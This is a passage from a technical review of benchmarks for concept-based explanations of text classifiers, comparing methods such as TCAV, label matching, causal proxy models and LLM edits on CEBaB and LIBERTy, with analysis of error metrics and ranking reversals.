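| Explainer | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| S-learner | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The two methods tie on L2, but TCAV's cosine error is no better than that of random predictions, which score 0.99.

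Abraham and colleagues say that TCAV's poor results need more analysis, but the way they adapted it suggests an explanation. The direction they use in BERT's internal representations separates reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't, without distinguishing praise from complaints. TCAV also doesn't take the concept's new value as an input, so for a given review it makes the same prediction whether the comment on service becomes positive or is removed.

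TCAV's predictions also appear to be close to 0. An explainer that always predicted 0 would have an L2 error and a norm difference both equal to the average size of the effects, and TCAV's two scores differ by only 0.01. The scores also suggest that this average size is about 0.55.

If so, the S-learner does no better on L2 than an explainer that always answers 0, even though it often gets the direction right. This tie is not surprising, because the S-learner's cosine error of 0.54 is close to the threshold of 0.5 derived above. The naive comparison of average outputs between groups of reviews does even worse on L2, at 0.65, despite a cosine error of 0.64. Anyone choosing by L2 alone would prefer TCAV to the naive comparison, although TCAV provides almost no information about the direction of an effect.

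Toker and colleagues average the three distances into a single error score. This would separate the tied methods, with 0.70 for TCAV and 0.53 for the S-learner. But reporting the distances separately is more informative, because the average combines quantities on different scales and doesn't show whether an explainer gets the size or the direction wrong.

### Getting the order right

Some explainers return importance scores on an arbitrary scale, so the distance between a score and the reference effect means little. We can still check whether the scores rank effects correctly. Gat and colleagues introduced this criterion, called order-faithfulness, in 2023. An explainer is order-faithful if its expected score is higher for one concept change than for another exactly when the first change has the higher average effect.

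Explainers based on approximate counterfactuals meet this criterion if their errors average zero, because their expected score is then correct. But Gat and colleagues prove that an explainer that uses only the texts, the model's outputs and the concept's labels can't meet it in every setting. In the proof, they add a hidden confounder that always accompanies one value of the concept, and choose a model whose responses to the concept and the confounder cancel exactly. The observed data stay the same, so the explainer's scores don't change, but the true order of two effects is reversed. Unlike a real text classifier, the model in this proof has direct access to the hidden confounder, so the result shows that such failures are possible but doesn't establish how common they are.

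This version of order-faithfulness concerns only averages, but in 2026 Toker and colleagues applied the idea to individual effects. For each text and pair of concept changes, they subtract one reference effect from the other and do the same with the predictions. The score is the share of classes for which the two differences have the same sign, averaged over texts and pairs of changes.

Suppose that mentioning a low price raises the model's output for the washing-up liquid by 0.30 and mentioning fast delivery raises it by 0.10.

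| Predicted effect of low price | Predicted effect of fast delivery | Order | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | +0.01 | Right | 0.18 |
| +0.20 | +0.22 | Wrong | 0.11 |

The predictions in the first row are ten times too small but in the right order, while those in the second row are closer to the true values but in the wrong order. The first explainer is more useful for deciding which concept matters most, and the second for estimating how much the output would change.

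Order-faithfulness also weights every comparison equally, so reversing the order of effects of 0.101 and 0.100 counts as much as reversing 0.50 and 0.01. An explainer is guaranteed to order two effects correctly only if the gap between them is larger than its two errors combined. *TimeSAE* (2026), which explains models of time series, proves that its method preserves the order of effects when its approximation errors are small enough. Reference effects measured from human edits contain noise, so their order may also be wrong when two effects are close.

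Correlation, which Matton and colleagues use to compare explanations with effects across concepts, is also unaffected by scale. Explainer B's predictions for the four reviews are all too high, yet their correlation with the actual effects is 0.98.

### Why squared error rewards smoothing

An explainer has to give the same answer for inputs it can't tell apart. As with the constant answers above, the answer with the lowest mean squared error is the average effect over those inputs. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) describes this as a general property of squared error, which rewards forecasting the mean given the available information. For an explainer, that mean is a conditional concept effect.

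Suppose a concept change raises the output by 0.10 for 90 of 100 inputs and lowers it by 0.30 for the other 10. An explainer flags the output as likely to fall for 20 inputs, which include all 10 where it does fall and 10 where it rises. The table compares four ways of answering.

| Answers | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| +0.06 for every input | 0.0144 | 0.072 |
| +0.10 for every input | 0.0160 | 0.040 |
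| −0.30 if flagged, +0.10 otherwise | 0.0160 | 0.040 |
| −0.10 if flagged, +0.10 otherwise | 0.0080 | 0.040 |

Under squared error, an explainer that predicts the overall average for every input scores better than one that correctly predicts all 10 falls but also raises 10 false alarms. The best strategy is to predict −0.10 for flagged inputs, although no input has that effect. Absolute error doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the same score to an explainer that finds all the falls and one that finds none. An auditor looking for inputs on which a concept backfires should count how many of them the explainer finds and how many it misses.

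The L2 distance in *CEBaB* isn't squared, so it behaves more like absolute error, which rewards predicting the median. If more than half of the effects in a group are zero, the best single prediction is zero, however large the others are. The metric therefore favours explainers that predict effects close to zero.

The difference can change rankings. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares five forecasters using the means of their predicted distributions. Both the best and the worst forecaster differ between squared error and absolute error. When medians are used instead, absolute error ranks first the same forecaster that squared error ranks first using means.

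### Ten random reviews instead of one

Averaging several predictions smooths them, and Gat and colleagues found that it improved every method they tested on *CEBaB*. Even random matching improved. To predict the effect of good service on a review, this method picks a random review with good service and subtracts the model's output on the original from its output on the random one. Averaging over ten random reviews instead of using one reduced the mean error from 0.66 to 0.54. These figures combine the three distances and average over five models. The L2 error alone fell by 20%, from 0.89 to 0.72.

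The random reviews were no better matches, so the gain must come from averaging. Suppose a classifier is always certain of its rating and each of the five ratings is equally common, both among the random reviews and among the true counterfactuals. The prediction for a single random review matches the prediction for the true counterfactual 20% of the time and is otherwise at an L2 distance of 1.41 from it, so the mean error is 1.13. Averaging the predictions for ten random reviews reduces the mean error by 18%, to about 0.93. With very many reviews, the average is a probability of 0.2 for each rating, which never matches the true counterfactual's prediction but always has an error of 0.89. The reduction that Gat and colleagues measured is about what we would expect from averaging alone.

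Averaging also helped more than careful matching. A single review that matched the desired labels for all four aspects gave a mean error of 0.58, worse than averaging ten random reviews. Unless these two methods use the same number of matches, ranking them would therefore mostly measure how much averaging each one does.

Gat and colleagues correctly attribute the improvement to the lower variance of the approximation error. But their definition of an approximate counterfactual also assumes that the errors average to zero, so that enough matches would bring the error close to zero. Random matches don't satisfy this assumption for a particular review. As we add more of them, the prediction approaches the average output for all reviews with good service, whatever this diner thought of the food.

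A matching method that ranks reviews by similarity makes worse predictions when it uses too many matches. Gat and colleagues trained such a method, and its error fell until it used about 20 matches, then rose. With about 100 matches, the error was as high as with a single match.

Averaging is easier to justify for edits of the original review, because it reduces the wording error discussed earlier. It improved the results less than averaging random reviews did, probably because edits of the same review differ less from each other. The mean error fell from 0.30 to 0.28 for edits by ChatGPT, given a few examples, and from 0.28 to 0.24 for edits by a smaller model trained on human edits.

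Simple baselines can show how much of a score comes from smoothing. *Diversity by Design* (2025) describes a similar problem in biology, where common metrics often fail to detect models that predict the same average response whichever gene researchers alter. It adds one baseline that always predicts this average and another that simulates ideal performance using a technical duplicate of the experiment. For concept effects, the corresponding baselines would be the average effect of each concept change and a second human edit of the same review. A third useful baseline would always answer 0, since TCAV's L2 score shows how competitive that answer can be.

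## How have input-by-input benchmarks changed the ranking of explanation methods?

Input-by-input benchmarks have changed the ranking twice. The first, in 2022, showed that a simple baseline could match or beat most established explainers. Edits by language models then ranked first, but they dropped to near the bottom in 2026, when researchers scored them against texts from a simulated process instead of against human edits. So far, the source of the reference counterfactuals has affected the rankings more visibly than the choice between individual and average effects.

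### A baseline that most explainers could not beat

Abraham and colleagues made the first of these benchmarks, *CEBaB*, from crowdworkers' edits of restaurant reviews. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editor's goal. The researchers used only one version of each review to train the models that the methods would explain, so that those models couldn't learn the effects by comparing versions.

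They compared six existing explainers with a baseline, label matching, which uses another diner's review that has the desired labels for all four concepts. The table gives each method's error in explaining BERT's predictions of one to five stars, and lower is better.

| Explainer | How it predicts the effect | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | Compares the review with a real one that has the desired labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
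| S-learner | Fits a regression to the concept labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Removes the concept from the model's internal representation | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | Subtracts the average outputs of two groups of reviews | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the model so that its representation lacks the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity to a direction in the representation | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
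| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the prediction among the concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | Subtracts two random sets of probabilities | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Label matching has the lowest norm difference and roughly ties with INLP on cosine. Only the S-learner clearly beats it on L2.

The label-matching baseline is not very accurate, though. On an LSTM, an older kind of network, its L2 error is 0.86. CausaLM's scores on the LSTM look like those of an explainer that always predicts 0, because its L2 error and norm difference are both 0.76 and its cosine error is 1.00. If CausaLM did predict 0 there, then always predicting 0 would have given a lower L2 error than label matching.

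The ranking also depends on how much information each method uses. Label matching and the S-learner use the concept's new value and predicted labels for all four concepts. ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP use neither, so, like TCAV, they can't distinguish a complaint that turns into praise from one that disappears. INLP still does well on cosine, probably because both changes usually raise the rating.

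Some of the low-ranked methods were originally designed to measure effects across many inputs. TCAV measured the share of inputs that respond positively to a concept, and CausaLM estimated an average effect. Abraham and colleagues adapted both to single inputs and scored only individual effects, so their results don't show whether these methods would have ranked higher on average effects.

### Learning from edited pairs

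None of these explainers learned from edited pairs, but *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced one that does. A causal proxy model starts as a copy of the model being explained. In the simpler of two versions, it receives a review with a marker for the desired change, such as making the opinion of the service positive, and learns to predict the original model's output on the edited review. It can then predict the effect of the same change on reviews that nobody has edited.

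The researchers trained it on either 19,684 pairs produced by human editing or 74,574 pairs in which the counterfactual was another diner's review with suitable labels. They also asked GPT-3 to write counterfactual reviews after seeing examples of one kind of pair or the other. The table averages the three distances for BERT.

| Explainer | Pairs of different diners' reviews | Human edits |
|---|---|---|
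| S-learner | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Causal proxy model | 0.49 | 0.35 |

By the same measure, label matching scores 0.62. Learning from pairs helps, but the kind of pair matters more than the choice between GPT-3 and the causal proxy model. Using human-edited pairs instead of pairs of different diners' reviews reduced GPT-3's error by a third.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the counterfactuals matters. But the reference effects also come from human edits, so an explainer trained on such edits may learn how the editors write. The same crowdworkers could edit reviews in both the training and the test set. Individual style is probably a minor issue, because a classifier correctly identified which of ten workers had written a text only 14% of the time. However, all the editors were told to change one aspect and keep everything else constant, and an explainer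 could learn to imitate that kind of edit.

### Edits by language models take the lead

Gat and colleagues compared edits by language models with several kinds of matching on *CEBaB*. They explained five models and averaged the three distances over 24 concept changes. These are the results with a single edit or match per review:

| Explainer | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Edits by T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 |
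| Edits by ChatGPT, given a few examples | 0.30 |
| Edits by ChatGPT, given no examples | 0.32 |
| Matching with a purpose-built encoder | 0.52 |
| Label matching | 0.58 |
| Matching with a general-purpose sentence encoder | 0.59 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict the rating | 0.66 |
| Random matching | 0.66 |

An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, so that a program can search for the most similar text. The researchers trained the purpose-built encoder on ChatGPT's edits to identify good matches. Searching with it is up to 1,000 times faster than generating an edit, but its accuracy depends on which reviews are available. When the researchers added the human-written counterfactuals to the available reviews, its error fell from 0.52 to 0.09.

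The encoder trained to predict the rating did no better than random matching. A likely reason is that it matches reviews with similar ratings. For example, it might match a two-star review that complains about the service with a two-star review that describes good service and terrible food. The predicted effect of better service would then be close to zero.

T5 is much smaller than ChatGPT, but it was trained on human edits like those in the test. Here too, the benchmark may favor methods that imitate the editors.

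Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, where the concepts were the writer's apparent age, gender and job. Edits by ChatGPT had a mean error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the purpose-built encoder. But GPT-4 had written the reference counterfactuals by editing the tweets, so this test also compared edits with other edits, a limitation the researchers mention.

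### Hiding some of the concepts

All these tests assume that researchers have labels for every relevant concept. In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) hid one or two of the four *CEBaB* concepts from the explanation methods. A hidden concept can act as a confounder, so a regression without labels for food may attribute part of food's effect to service.

MCCE adds features to the regression to make up for the missing labels. It takes these features from a language model's internal representation of the review and removes any overlap with the visible labels. The table shows L2 errors for BERT.

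| Explainer | One concept hidden | Two concepts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Causal proxy model | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| MCCE | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| S-learner | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| Label matching | 1.52 | 1.52 |

We can't compare these errors with the earlier ones. The L2 error of label matching is the distance between the model's outputs on two texts, and two sets of probabilities can't be more than √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Gao and Chen must therefore have used a different output, probably the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

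Hiding a second concept raised the S-learner's error by 17%, compared with about 3% for MCCE and the causal proxy model. The ranking of the methods stayed nearly the same. One practical advantage of MCCE is that it doesn't need edited pairs for training.

MCCE probably beats the S-learner because of Gao and Chen's formula for the effect, which subtracts the model's actual output from the regression's prediction for the changed labels. The improvement probably doesn't come from correcting the bias from missing concepts, because in an ordinary linear regression, adding features that don't overlap with the service label leaves the coefficient for service unchanged.

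Suppose a model's output for a review is 0.80. The S-learner predicts 0.60 from the review's labels and 0.40 when the service label is changed to bad. The difference between its two predictions is −0.20, but the formula gives 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40. With its extra features, MCCE might predict 0.78 and 0.58, so the formula gives 0.58 − 0.80 = −0.22. Both regressions estimate the same effect of service, −0.20, but MCCE scores better because its prediction for the original review is closer to the model's output.

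### A simulated benchmark reverses the order

In *LIBERTy*, Toker and colleagues replaced the human edits with counterfactuals from simulated worlds. In its three datasets, a model predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and job applicants' quality from their personal statements. The texts average over 300 words, much longer than most restaurant reviews, and the test sets contain 3,247 pairs.

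The researchers explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on the simulated texts and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. They tested eight explainers: edits by Gemini, five kinds of matching, ConceptSHAP and LEACE, which removes a concept from the model's internal representation.

The table shows the mean error for individual effects (lower is better) and two scores for ranking effects correctly (higher is better). The last column is the average over the three datasets.

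| Explainer | Individual error | Individual order | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Label matching | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching with a sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Matching with an untrained DeBERTa encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
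| LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP | Not scored | Not scored | 0.41 |

"Untrained" here means that DeBERTa had its usual general training but no training on the task.

Two methods rank very differently on this benchmark than on *CEBaB*. Edits by ChatGPT had about half the error of label matching on *CEBaB*, but edits by Gemini have a larger error here than every kind of matching. An encoder trained on the task ranks first here, although it was no better than random matching on *CEBaB*.

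### Why did the order reverse?

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way reference counterfactuals are made. Language models edit text much as people do, which helps them only when the references are also edits. In Toker and colleagues' own benchmark, the references follow from equations that the editing model doesn't have access to. In one example, changing a nurse from male to female also moves the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care, because gender influences department in the simulation. Gemini couldn't reliably predict such changes without the equations.

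The results of Wu and colleagues fit this explanation, since GPT-3 did much better after seeing human edits. But the explanation can't be complete, because label matching has a lower error than Gemini's edits even though it doesn't reproduce the nurse's change of department either. Label matching misses that change because it looks for a text where all the other concepts keep their original values.

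The task-trained encoder probably also succeeds because it is similar to some of the explained models. The encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same labels from simulated texts. The table compares it with a general-purpose sentence encoder, averaging over the three datasets.

| Explained model | Trained on the simulated texts | Error with sentence encoder | Error with task-trained encoder | Error with Gemini's edits |
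|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Yes | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| T5 | Yes | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Yes | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1 | No | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Training the encoder on the task reduces the error by 0.33 when the explained model is also a DeBERTa. The reduction is about half as large for the other two trained models, and at most 0.05 for Llama and GPT-4o. The method's first-place ranking therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers chose to explain. Its advantage is likely to be much smaller for anyone explaining a large model they haven't trained.

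For DeBERTa's predictions from the nurse interviews, the error is only 0.11, which is surprisingly low for a method that relies on texts about other nurses. On *CEBaB*, the purpose-built encoder achieved a similar error only when it could choose the true counterfactual. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but it would be worth checking how the encoder finds such good matches.

Gemini's edits also do worse than the other kinds of matching, which the encoder's similarity to the explained models doesn't explain. Averaging may be part of the reason. The matching methods average the three best matches, whereas Gemini appears to have written one edit per text. On *CEBaB*, averaging ten edits instead of using one reduced the error by 7% to 14%. A similar reduction here would lower Gemini's error from 0.55 to between 0.47 and 0.51, about the same as the sentence encoder's but still higher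 than label matching's.

The choice of prompt matters less. In the scores Toker and colleagues report for job applications, a prompt that covered all the other concepts had a slightly lower error (0.54) than the one they describe as the best of the four (0.57).

Writing style could also partly explain why the edits did badly. GPT-4o wrote the original texts, the matches and the reference counterfactuals, while Gemini wrote the edits. Models trained on GPT-4o's writing might respond to the change of style as well as the change of concept. But the edits also did badly for Llama, which had no such training.

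The strangest result came from Llama's disease predictions, where Gemini's edits put only 10% of the effects in the right order, far fewer than we would expect from guessing. This is most likely because many edits didn't change Llama's output. Those edits all give a predicted effect of 0, and the metric counts a tie as wrong when the reference effects differ. Averaging three matches makes exact ties less common.

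The reversal doesn't hold when GPT-4o assesses job applications. In that case, Gemini's edits have an error of 0.43, while the five kinds of matching have errors between 0.50 and 0.58.

I think the similarity between human and model edits is a plausible reason for part of the reversal, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to isolate its effect. The texts, the explained models, the language model that writes the edits and the number of matches all changed along with the references. A better test would be to ask people to edit some of the simulated texts and score the same explainers against both the human edits and the simulated counterfactuals.

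### How strongly the explained models respond

The ranking is also less informative for models that barely respond to the concepts. The table shows some of the sensitivity scores Toker and colleagues calculated for the nurse interviews. A higher score means a stronger response. The last row gives the concept's effect on the true label in the simulation.

| Model | Race | Gender | Age | Department | Seniority |
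|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 | 0.595 | 0.831 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 | 1.308 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 | 1.203 | 0.413 |
| True effect | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 | 1.232 | 0.560 |

Every concept has a weak and almost equal effect on Llama's predictions. None of the explainers ranked the individual effects well, with scores between 0.32 and 0.56. Small effects of similar size are hard to rank, so Llama's results on these interviews are of little use for deciding which explainer is best.

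Toker and colleagues suspect that the developers of Llama and GPT-4o deliberately reduced the models' sensitivity to demographic concepts. Llama's results don't support this, since its sensitivity to department and seniority is just as low. GPT-4o's sensitivity to gender and age is well below the true effect, which fits their explanation, but its sensitivity to race is above the true effect.

The result for race may have more to do with the nurse's department than with race itself. In the simulation, race influences department, and GPT-4o's predictions are very sensitive to department. Changing a nurse's race could therefore change the prediction even if GPT-4o did not use race directly. To test this, we would need to change race while holding department and the other concepts fixed.

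Toker and colleagues conclude that Qwen reflects the true effects best among the models they trained, which is correct for the nurse interviews but not for job applications. In the nurse interviews, Qwen's sensitivity differs from the true effect by about 0.10 on average over all seven concepts, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa. For job applications, DeBERTa is slightly closer, with an average difference of 0.18 compared with 0.22 for Qwen.

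### Does scoring average effects change the ranking?

*LIBERTy* also lets readers compare how explainers rank on individual and average effects. For average effects, Toker and colleagues ranked the concepts by their importance scores and checked how many pairs of concepts each explainer put in the right order. The six explainers that they tested on all three datasets at both levels rank in the same order at each level, with the task-trained encoder first and Gemini's edits last.

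The agreement is weaker for single models. When GPT-4o predicts violence from the nurse interviews, Gemini's edits rank last of the six at ordering individual effects, with a score of 0.57, but tie for first on average effects, with 0.95. When GPT-4o assesses job applications, the task-trained encoder ranks first on individual effects and last on average effects.

We would expect some reversals like these, because errors on individual inputs can cancel in an average. But the average scores for a single model rest on very few comparisons. The nurse interviews have seven concepts, which form 21 pairs, and the job applications have eight, which form 28. The task-trained encoder came last with 18 of 28 pairs ordered correctly, compared with 22 for the best explainers. A few concepts with similar effects could account for this difference.

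Changing the source of the counterfactuals has had a much clearer effect, moving language-model edits from first place to near the bottom, but researchers haven't tested the choice between individual and average effects as thoroughly. The order of the concepts doesn't show whether an explainer gets the size of an average effect right, or even its sign, because the importance scores ignore signs. A more direct test would use the pairs in *LIBERTy* to measure how far the same explainers' predicted average effects are from the actual ones.
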